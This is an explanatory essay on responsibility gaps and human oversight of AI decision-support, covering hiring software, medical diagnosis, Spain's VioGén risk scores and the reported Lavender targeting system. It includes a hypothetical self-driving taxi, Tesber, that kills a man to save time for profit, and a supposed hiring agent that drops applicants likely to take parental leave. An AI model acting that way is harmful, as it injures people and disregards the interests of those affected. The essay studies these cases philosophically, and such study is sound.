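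Tracing has a similar problem. Suppose software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and the reasons don't settle the choice. The doctor can give reasons for choosing the patient who got it. But if the other patient's family asks why he didn't, she has no good answer, because there were good reasons for choosing him too. Kozlovski adds that people who find such a choice perplexing may simply accept the recommendation, which makes the decision less their own.

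He suggests three directions for further work. Software could flag these cases for a person to decide. Designers could build in a way of deciding them, for example by stipulating a more exact criterion, or by letting a person commit to one option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks can create a new reason to choose it. Or they could look for ways of achieving control that don't centre on reasons. He also warns that software that declined to make recommendations in such cases wouldn't be much use if the cases are common.

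That warning has less force for decision-support systems than for self-driving cars, because a person already makes the decision. Hiring software could present April and two others as equally eligible, without ranking them. Herbert would then have to choose, and he might be unable to prove his choice was best, but that is also true when he hires without software. He can still show that he chose among eligible people for a legitimate reason. Kozlovski concedes that explanations may be good enough for accountability if they show that a decision didn't rest on bad reasons, and April's complaint is that the decision about her did rest on bad reasons.

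### A gap in control

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the effort to make sure someone is responsible addresses the wrong problem. They say there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that a machine may expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap. In *Artificial agents* (2024), they say this gap arises when an agent's actual causal control doesn't match the moral control it ought to have or imitate. They also propose a "duty of moral control".

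Suppose Herbert's company trains him well, puts his name on every decision and keeps using software that discriminates. April can now blame someone, but the next Black woman who applies will have the same problem. The software was unacceptable before April applied, whether or not anyone is to blame for it, and people can miss this when they look for someone responsible.

The idea of acceptable risk needs a standard, and it is hard to say what that standard should be. Simpson and Müller accept some gaps in blame as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can and have protected each person from harm. They compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that it is disputed whether anyone can set a comparable standard for AI.

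Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument also concerns blame, so at most it rules out the culpability gap. A patient whose doctor can't explain a diagnosis lacks something even if the software's risk is acceptable. Their proposal is closer to meaningful human control than it first appears, since both depend on whether a machine responds to what matters morally. A later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), keeps the concept of a responsibility gap but revises it, dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

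### Two judgments and a tiebreaker

Some workflows try to keep a person behind every decision without asking that person to check the software's output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested one for yes-or-no questions:

1. A person and an AI system judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

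If people are right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right with probability

*pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + *pm*(1 − *p*)

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with them, and where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, the procedure would be right 92.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three people 89.6 percent. The procedure would also need an average of 1.26 people per case, compared with 2.32 for a vote that stops as soon as two people agree.

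Berger and colleagues then applied the procedure to decisions that people and machines had already made in six datasets:

| Task | Cases | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from magnified (dermoscopic) images | 100 | 157 | Neural network |
| Skin cancer, from other images | 100 | 145 | Neural network |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Neural network |
| Predicting whether police will rearrest a defendant | 1,000 | 400 | Logistic regression |
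| Geopolitical forecasts (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 52 | 111 | Time series regression |
| Geopolitical forecasts (ForecastBench) | 422 | 500 | Language model |

The procedure was more accurate than a three-person majority vote in all six datasets. The improvement ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrest to 10.4 for the dermoscopic images, and the procedure needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. But it was always less accurate than the machine alone. It did better in the example above because the example assumed independent mistakes. In these datasets, the people and machines agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. An organisation that adopted the procedure for tasks like these would give up some accuracy to keep a person behind every decision.

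Berger and colleagues say that their procedure "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability", because at least one person approves every result. That claim is too strong, though the procedure does help trace responsibility. The first person judges the case before seeing any output, so they have their own reasons and can explain them. The doubt about Herbert, whether he stopped thinking once he saw the recommendation, doesn't arise. The tiebreaker needs the same protection. In the reanalysis, her answer was also independent, but in an office she would know there had been a disagreement, and might defer to the machine if she learned which answer it gave.

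But neither person needs to know anything about the machine, so the procedure doesn't ensure that anyone understands it. Whoever sets the machine's cut-off most needs to understand it. If a benefits agency set the machine to flag every claim as fraudulent, a claim would succeed only if both officers thought it valid. If the machine flagged none, one officer's approval would be enough. These are the two voting rules that gave opposite results for who is responsible, and an administrator could move from one towards the other by changing the cut-off.

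Suppose Herbert's company adopted the procedure. He wants to shortlist April, the biased software recommends against it, and a second manager reads her file and turns her down. April can now ask the second manager why, which is an improvement. But fair software might have recommended her too, and she would have been on the shortlist. The bias has made her face an extra review. To discover this, the company would have to count how often the software forces a tiebreak for Black women compared with other applicants.

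### From approving every case to checking a sample

An organisation can also reduce the human part of the decision in stages. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so it has to respond to fewer reasons, which makes the tracking condition easier to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the same approach for self-driving cars, which could have their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

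The tracing condition applies to different people at each stage. For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a bad prescription and is an obvious person to hold responsible, if she has time to assess the case and doesn't approve by habit. During the next 400, she can correct a mistake and warn others, but the patient may already have used the treatment. Once sampling begins, no physician sees most of the prescriptions, so in those cases the system no longer supports a physician's decision. Someone else then has to meet the condition, namely whoever chose the treatments, decided which patients the system must refer to a doctor, and judged the early results good enough to relax the checks.

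Those early results support only a limited conclusion. If the system made a serious mistake with 3 percent of patients, reviewers would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among the first 100. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the same reasoning rules out rates above roughly 0.6 percent, assuming that reviewers notice every mistake and later patients resemble the earlier ones. That limit may be low enough for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for drugs that can kill.

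*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes what oversight requires when nobody approves individual actions. It covers AI agents that carry out long series of small steps, such as handling a researcher's correspondence, but the account also fits the clinic's sampling stage. A person sets the rules in advance, including when the system must hand a case over, then inspects what happened and revises the rules. That person has to answer for the results even if they aren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The paper distinguishes doing this job from only being assigned it. A physician who reads the weekly sample but can't change the rules or stop the system isn't in a position to do it.

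## Taking on responsibility, blaming the machine, or accepting the gap

Careful design makes it more likely that somebody is responsible when a decision goes wrong, but April could still lose the post because of a bias that everyone missed despite taking proper care to look for it. Some philosophers accept that nobody is at fault in such a case and ask what should happen next. A person could volunteer to take responsibility, April could blame the software, or everyone could accept that nobody is responsible.

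### Signing a blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply to Sparrow's argument that nobody could be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They propose that a president or general should, as a condition of holding office, accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever such weapons do. In return for the prestige of the office, she agrees to take the blame and any punishment for acts she neither ordered nor foresaw. She also gets the praise if the weapons behave well. If nobody will accept these terms, they argue, the army should not use the weapons.

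Champagne and Tonkens compare the person who takes on responsibility to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct even when no clear causal chain leads back to her. They admit that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, because only an agreement connects the person to the act. Unlike a scapegoat, though, the officeholder must be informed and willing. If somebody forces her to sign, whoever forced her is arguably responsible instead. They also expect a practical benefit, since a commander who faces punishment for a weapon's mistakes has good reason to make sure it behaves properly.

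It is hard to see how signing could make anyone blameworthy, though, because blame is a response to fault. If the commander should have known that the weapon was too dangerous to use, she is to blame whether or not she signed. If she took every reasonable precaution, signing doesn't put her at fault. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend defaults, but it would make no sense to resent the guarantor for the default. An agreement in advance can therefore oblige the commander to explain, apologise, pay or resign, but it can't make her blameworthy.

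The philosopher Maximilian Kiener defends a less demanding form of taking responsibility. Kiener (2025) argues that it could be a normative power, meaning an ability to change what one owes others by declaring it, as in making a promise. The person takes on answerability, which, according to Altehenger and colleagues, Kiener understands as an obligation to explain and justify conduct. Someone can have this obligation without being at fault.

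Unlike the blank check, this kind of declaration could also come after the harm. Herbert could tell April that he will find out how the software ranked her and report back, and he would then owe her that. A stranger who made the same offer would have little to tell her, so it makes sense only from people who helped to develop or use the software. They might not volunteer, but a company could make answerability a condition of certain jobs, which is fairer than demanding that employees accept punishment for things they couldn't prevent.

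In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Even if he is right, one person coming forward would still help April, because she would know whom to approach.

### Who can sign

Advance agreements could also produce paid scapegoats. Suppose a company creates a job whose holder accepts responsibility for everything its hiring software recommends. If the job pays $50,000 a year more than the holder expects to lose in penalties, somebody will probably take it, and the company won't have to improve the software.

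Champagne and Tonkens can partly answer this, because in their proposal the person who signs also decides whether to use the weapons. A president who finds the risk too high can leave them in storage. Herbert has no such power, since the company chose the software and he might have to give up his job to avoid signing. His consent would mean little, and punishing him would not give the people who control the software a reason to fix it. The proposal would work better for an executive who could withdraw the software. Champagne and Tonkens apply it only to fully autonomous weapons, not to decision-support systems, because they think people can already be responsible for what less autonomous weapons do.

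### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that some people have to take responsibility even though they are not to blame and never agreed to do so. Suppose an angry child at a family dinner pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood part of being a parent.

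Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's behaviour moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where a person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The person then has reason to do much of what a guilty person would have to do. Engineers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data, decide what to reward and judge when the training is finished. Their profession also puts them in a good position to correct the system's mistakes. Goetze concludes that when the system does harm, engineers must try to put things right and help the victims understand what happened.

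The account covers a system's users as well as its builders, and it fits Herbert well. He adopted the recommendation as his decision, and perhaps nobody can say how much of the rejection was his own judgment. Goetze also discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel a kind of regret that a bystander wouldn't, and to want to make amends. Herbert likewise can't treat April's rejection as something he merely witnessed.

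Goetze's way of measuring entanglement is less convincing. Goetze holds that an entanglement is stronger when the relevant role matters more to the person's identity, and that only strong entanglements produce obligations, while weak ones produce reasons that other reasons can outweigh. A recruiter who took pride in his work would then owe April more than one who cared only about his salary. It would be fairer to ask how much each person contributed to the decision and what they can do to put it right.

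### A radiologist who defers

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) discusses a case much like Herbert's. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has perhaps disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

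The radiologist may be to blame. Suppose the system is right in 90 percent of disagreements like this one. That leaves a 10 percent chance of cancer, so if the 5 percent cut-off from the mole example applies here, he should recommend a biopsy. He could therefore be right to trust the system's judgment over his own and still be wrong to skip the biopsy. The case contains a responsibility gap only if the remaining risk was low enough to justify skipping it.

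Lang and colleagues think that systems whose workings nobody can inspect leave four responsibilities unassigned. They want to share these out:

| Responsibility | Who should take it on |
|---|---|
| Anticipating when, and for which patients, the system will go wrong | Developers and their companies |
| Explaining to patients how the system reached its recommendation | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Answering for harm that has already happened | Clinicians and hospitals |
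| Preventing the same error from happening again | Developers and their companies |

They argue that these people should take responsibility because they chose to build or use such a system, knowing that it would sometimes make mistakes nobody could explain. Doing without the system would have meant accepting more human error. They also borrow Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", which applies when an act would be especially praiseworthy and omitting it would be wrong, but nobody could be blamed for omitting it.

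That last combination is hard to accept here. If the radiologist knows it is wrong to refuse the family an explanation and could easily talk to them, they seem entitled to blame him for refusing, even if they don't blame him for the death.

Another problem is that people may be unable to fulfil the duties they take on. Lang and colleagues identify the gaps using the principle that people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it. Clinicians can't explain how an uninspectable system reached its diagnosis, so it is unclear whether they have a duty to, and promising to explain it doesn't help. They can promise to say what they know about the system's record and why they relied on it. Similarly, developers can promise to retrain the system on its errors, but not to prevent every repetition.

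Lang and colleagues suggest the radiologist might say that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that he is sorry he failed in his duty to protect the patient's health. But this sounds like a confession, and they believe he did nothing blameworthy. He could instead say that not recommending a biopsy was his decision, give his reasons, and tell the family what the hospital will do for them.

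An apology may also lead to a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that if the system reduces errors overall, clinicians should face less liability than before. Lower liability overall may reassure the hospital, but it is little comfort to a radiologist whose apology is used in court.

### Blaming the software itself

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can themselves be blameworthy, but only in the attributability sense. They mean that a system's conduct can show that it lacks good will, which makes it fitting to judge the system negatively and disapprove of it. They don't claim that anyone may punish it or demand an answer from it.

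Their example is Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit. One night it detects a man lying in a narrow lane. It can't drive around him, turning back would cost time, and its passengers aren't looking, so it runs him over. A human driver who did this for the same reason would be ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is blameworthy too:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by its lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. (An intrinsic desire doesn't depend on a more basic one.)
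2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires. On one theory, a desire is a tendency to do whatever one believes will bring about a certain result. On another, it is a state of a learning system that responds to rewards. Tesber desires profit on both theories.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. This lack explains what it did, because its designers could easily have given it such a desire, and it would then have stopped.

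They admit that the second step is less certain if desires require feelings. The fourth step is meant to exclude dogs and toddlers, who couldn't easily have acquired a desire to avoid killing. Oddly, this step makes Tesber blameworthy partly because an engineer could have reprogrammed it. The same fact counts against the engineer, who was reckless to put a taxi on the road with profit as its only goal. So Tesber may deserve disapproval, but there is no responsibility gap in its case.

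The argument applies less well to systems that only advise. A program that turns applications into scores doesn't choose means to an end, so on the first theory of desire it has no desires. The argument fits better if a company tells an AI agent to fill a vacancy as cheaply as possible, and the agent might then drop applicants who seem likely to take parental leave. Even then, the agent would be blameworthy for its recommendation and not for the rejection, which is Herbert's act. Its blameworthiness wouldn't excuse Herbert either, just as a prejudiced assistant's guilt doesn't excuse a manager who should have noticed the prejudice.

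According to Altehenger and colleagues, a person can use this kind of blame to protest against what happened, show commitment to the values at stake and start a conversation about them. April could do all of that by condemning the ranking as unjust. But the blame they describe doesn't involve resentment, and the software can't make amends, so she would still lack most of what Baum and colleagues think she needs.

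### Making the software a legal person

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns because doing so is useful. This avoids the question of what an AI system is really like. The society can divide the bundle, for instance by making a system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote.

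Leibo and colleagues take one of their precedents from maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

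One objection to personhood for machines is that sanctions on a machine don't make anyone suffer. Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's point about punishing machines, and add that a fine on a company works because people lose money. This is a good objection to personhood as a means of punishment, but personhood could still be useful for compensation, since a victim can spend the seized money whether or not anyone has suffered.

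Herbert's software, however, has a known owner and probably no money of its own. A court can hold the vendor or the employer liable directly. If making the software a legal person limited April's claim to the funds the vendor had set aside for it, she might receive less than she would otherwise.

### Gaps worth keeping

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision sacrifices one of them, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. He argues that the conflict remains for the person choosing, even though some philosophers deny that the dilemma is real, on the grounds that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible or that one patient has more healthy years to gain. Danaher says that if he gives his money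 to a deworming charity because it does more good, he still can't forget the homeless people he might have helped.

Danaher describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. They persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, they delegate it to someone else, or they make it and live with the consequences. He calls the last "responsibilisation", a term that Lang and colleagues adopt for their own proposal. Each has drawbacks. Delegating to another person, for instance, leaves that person with the burden. Danaher argues that delegating to a machine can have less serious drawbacks, but only if we accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the results. He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and he warns that some systems make tragic choices worse.

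The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) raises the possibility that people should sometimes overcome their desire to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

The benefit that Danaher describes largely disappears if a person still has to approve the decision. Suppose software recommends which patient should get the ventilator, and the doctor must approve. If she thinks the case through, she makes the tragic choice herself, with advice. If she approves without thinking, she may feel relieved because she believes the machine decided, but she is mistaken about her own part, since she could have refused. It is also careless to approve a decision about someone's life without considering it.

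The hospital could spare her the choice only by letting the system allocate ventilators without her approval. Someone would then have to decide in advance how the system should allocate them, including how much a patient's age should count. That is probably less distressing than choosing between two people at the bedside, but it is still a tragic choice, and whoever makes it can be asked to defend it.

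Many decisions that people make with software aren't tragic in Danaher's sense. Herbert has to disappoint every applicant except one, but he doesn't wrong the others if he chooses fairly. April complains that the choice was unfair, and Danaher's argument gives her no reason to accept unfair treatment. The argument is more persuasive for the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator. They may come to accept that nobody deserves blame, but they could still want compensation. The argument doesn't settle that question, since Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability, according to a review in Jotwell. The family could also still ask how the hospital made the decision, and sparing a doctor from blame is no reason to refuse them an answer.

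## How much of the decision the person really controls

A doctor who thinks carefully about a ventilator recommendation and a doctor who approves it by habit can leave identical records, showing that the software recommended something and the doctor agreed. If people usually shape the outcome, it makes sense to look at them first when something goes wrong. But if they usually just confirm what the software recommends, Herbert's approval of April's rejection is weak evidence that he decided it.

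### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on the person's contribution. Suppose somebody already knows what the system recommended. They may still be uncertain about what will happen, and in this model any remaining uncertainty comes from the person who decides. If *Y* is the system's output and *Z* is the outcome, then in the simplest case the person's share is

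H(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ H(*Z*)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability *p* times log₂(1/*p*). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. H(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about the outcome once the system's output is known. Douer and Meyer call the ratio a measure of responsibility, by which they mean causal responsibility, not blame.

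Suppose Herbert's software recommends rejecting half of the applicants, and he overrides it equally often in both directions. He then still rejects half of them, so H(*Z*) is 1, and his share depends only on how often he overrides:

| Recommendations overridden | Herbert's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

Herbert's share depends on how poorly the software's output predicts his decisions, not on the proportion of cases he changes. It reaches 0.72 when he overrides only a fifth of the recommendations. If he reversed every recommendation, his share would be 0, because anyone who saw the output could predict his decision.

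The measure doesn't show how well Herbert decides. If he ignored the software and tossed a coin for each applicant, his share would be 1. A careful reviewer who read every file and agreed with the software each time because it was right would have a share of 0. She may still have guidance control if she would have rejected a bad recommendation. Her employer could test this by planting bad recommendations among the real ones, but the ordinary records would look the same if she had never opened a file.

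The share is also an average over many cases. Douer and Meyer designed it to compare systems in advance, so a share of 0.72 doesn't make Herbert 72 percent responsible for what happened to April.

They applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator has her own source of information, knows how reliable the weapon is, and makes the best possible use of both. If the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 percent, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. Her share is the same whether she must authorise each attack (a human in the loop) or can only abort it (a human on the loop), as long as she has enough time.

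The operator's share rises again if she and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because she then has good reason to stop following recommendations that depend on priorities she doesn't share. In one example, her share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, even though the weapon is still three times as good as she is at recognising targets.

### Inspectors with a red and green light

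Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students in Tel Aviv who played factory inspectors. They had to accept or reject items, each shown as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the two groups overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's result for the item. Students earned a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

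In the first experiment, 60 students each used two systems, one that was right 69 percent of the time and one that was right 87 percent. Half of the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and without help they would have been right about 69 percent of the time. The other half had an easier task and would have been right about 87 percent of the time. Each student judged 100 items with each system, and the last 50 counted toward the results.

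In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two versions of the better system. One version weighted mistakes the same way the students' scoring did. The other flagged items on slight evidence, so it caught nearly every defective one but also flagged 65 percent of the intact ones.

The table compares the share that the model predicted, the share that Douer and Meyer measured, and the students' ratings of their own contribution:

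| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Better, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Better, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

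The model's predictions were mostly close, and were badly wrong only when students with the hard task used the better system and shared its priorities. These students should have followed the light almost every time, but they overestimated their own ability and kept nearly half of the control. This is the opposite of automation bias. The setting may have encouraged it, because the students had 30 seconds for each item and, unlike Herbert, learned at once whether they had been right.

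The students' ratings followed their measured contributions closely. But these ratings came from questions about how much they had used the system and whether they could have done as well without it, so "felt responsibility" here means how much they felt they had contributed. A separate question was whether a person who uses such a system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, students with the hard task and the better system answered this with an average of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Answers to different questions are hard to compare, but perhaps these students thought someone can be responsible for a process without contributing much to it.

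### Deferring too much and too little

Walter (2023) cites another experiment, run online by Biermann and colleagues, in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations. This is compatible with the Tel Aviv students' behaviour, since people can override a system often and still choose the wrong cases. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of someone's oversight unless we also know how many of them corrected a mistake.

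Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe both excessive and insufficient deference as trust that doesn't match what the system can do. Some users approve whatever a system produces, and others stop using a good one after seeing it fail once. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that fluent, confident output can lead people to accept a flawed conclusion too early. This is an obvious danger with language models, which write equally fluently whether they are right or wrong.

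Ahmed and colleagues add that detailed explanations can increase automation bias, because overloaded users stop trying to follow them and trust the system instead. If so, the reason-giving software that Baum and colleagues want for Herbert could make him less careful when he has hundreds of applications to read. But Ahmed and colleagues base their account of how these risks interact on a synthesis of research from several fields, and they present it as something for others to test.

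### Risk scores in Spain

A low rate of overrides is hard to interpret outside the laboratory, as the Spanish police's VioGén system illustrates. An officer enters answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon, and the software estimates the risk that he will attack the woman again. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), women with high scores received regular patrols near their homes, access to a shelter and monitoring of the abuser's movements, while those with low scores got less help. In November 2024 Spain had more than 100,000 active cases, and the system had rated about 85 percent of the women as facing little risk.

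Spain trains its officers to overrule the system, but they rarely seem to do so. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same figure and concludes that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm. A report in the AI Incident Database says officers raise the score even less often when they feel overworked.

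The effect of workload is a bad sign, because the woman's danger doesn't depend on how busy the officer is. But the 95 percent figure alone doesn't show that the algorithm determines the outcome. The officers may have agreed with most scores for good reasons. They also influence the score when they choose how to record an unclear answer, and the same report warns that women may get different scores depending on who files the case. Douer and Meyer's measure would miss this influence, because it counts everything that affects the outcome through the score as the system's contribution.

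Even a few overrides can matter a lot when high scores are rare. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two scores, that the software rates 90 percent of women as low risk, and that officers raise the score in 5 percent of all cases. Then a third of the women with a high score have it because an officer raised it. The officers' share is about 0.46, compared with 0.29 when Herbert overrides 5 percent of his recommendations.

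The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the VioGén algorithm rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the score and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. An officer had the power to raise the score, but the rate at which officers override scores can't show whether that officer considered doing so, or what a careful officer would have noticed. An investigator would have to find out what the police knew about her the night they accepted the score.

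### Twenty seconds for a target

In a war, officers may have only seconds to check a recommendation. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to a passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

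Fortune (2024), summarizing the report, puts the system's accuracy at 90 percent. An officer who took 20 seconds for each target could approve 180 in an hour, and about 18 of those would be mistakes. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman the system had marked, but not a man it had wrongly marked as a fighter. So even an officer who did this check conscientiously would have almost no control over the second kind of mistake, which mattered most.

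Fortune also reports that the army decided in advance to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. If so, whoever set that limit and approved the wholesale use of the lists had much more control over who died than the officer who had 20 seconds to decide.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

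The two accounts conflict about what the system does and whether officers had to check its output. They conflict less about how long the checks took, because the statement mostly describes what the rules require, and an officer can rush a required check. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems. Records of how long each approval took and how often officers refused one would settle much of the dispute about human control.

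### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, had already made a more general argument of this kind about civilian government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued as follows:

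1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore don't protect the public from faulty algorithms.
4. But they make it look as if somebody is in control, so agencies find it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and both agencies and vendors find it easier to avoid accountability for the harm.

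Green concludes that governments should rely on institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The evidence for the second step is strong but not uniform. Green describes judges who did harm by overriding risk scores, but also staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught errors in the scores they used to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The staff probably caught these errors partly because they had other information about each family to compare with the score. Working conditions also matter. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in Ford School 2025). An agency can change those conditions, so some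 failures of oversight result from understaffing rather than from a limit on what people can do.

Walter concludes more narrowly from similar evidence that people should oversee AI only where someone has shown that their oversight prevents harm in the case at hand. This standard, which is close to the first stage of Green's proposal, would allow the oversight in Allegheny County but rule out an officer who checks only whether a target is male.

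The fourth step is harder to prove, because it depends on what agencies would do without an oversight rule. The rule does harm if it keeps a faulty algorithm in use that agencies would otherwise give up, but even weak oversight may be better than none if they would otherwise let the algorithm decide alone. Agencies probably differ in this. A government that could never openly hand over sentencing to software might accept software that advises judges, whereas an agency that wants to cut costs might willingly remove the caseworker.

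People would also have to carry out institutional oversight, and they could become complacent too. Their task would be easier, though, because they could look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

### What a veto is worth

Suppose hiring software gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each override either corrects one of the 100 mistakes or reverses one of the 900 correct answers, so a reviewer's overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes and wrongly reverses 5 percent of the correct answers fixes 50 cases and gets 45 wrong, a net gain of 5. If she wrongly reverses 10 percent, she gets 90 wrong, and the company would make fewer errors by using the software alone.

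The students in Tel Aviv who had the hard task and the better system were right about 84 percent of the time, while the system alone would have been right about 87 percent of the time. But the students who were about as good as the system reached about 90 percent with its help, because they combined its assessments with information of their own.

Accuracy is the wrong standard when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose failing to protect a woman in danger is 20 times as bad as sending patrols to a woman who doesn't need them. As in the mole example, a Spanish officer should then raise a low score whenever she thinks the chance of another attack is above about 5 percent. Most of the women whose scores she raised would have been safe anyway, so most of her overrides would count as errors in an accuracy test. She would still be right to make them.

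Similarly, the students in the second experiment were right to rely less on the version that flagged items on slight evidence. It could tell defective items from intact ones as well as the other version, but its verdicts were right only about 61 percent of the time because its designers had chosen a different cut-off. So before deferring to a system because of its ability, a person needs to know which errors its designers were trying to avoid. Kozlovski also argues that the reasons often don't settle a choice. In those cases a veto doesn't reduce accuracy, because neither answer is the right one.

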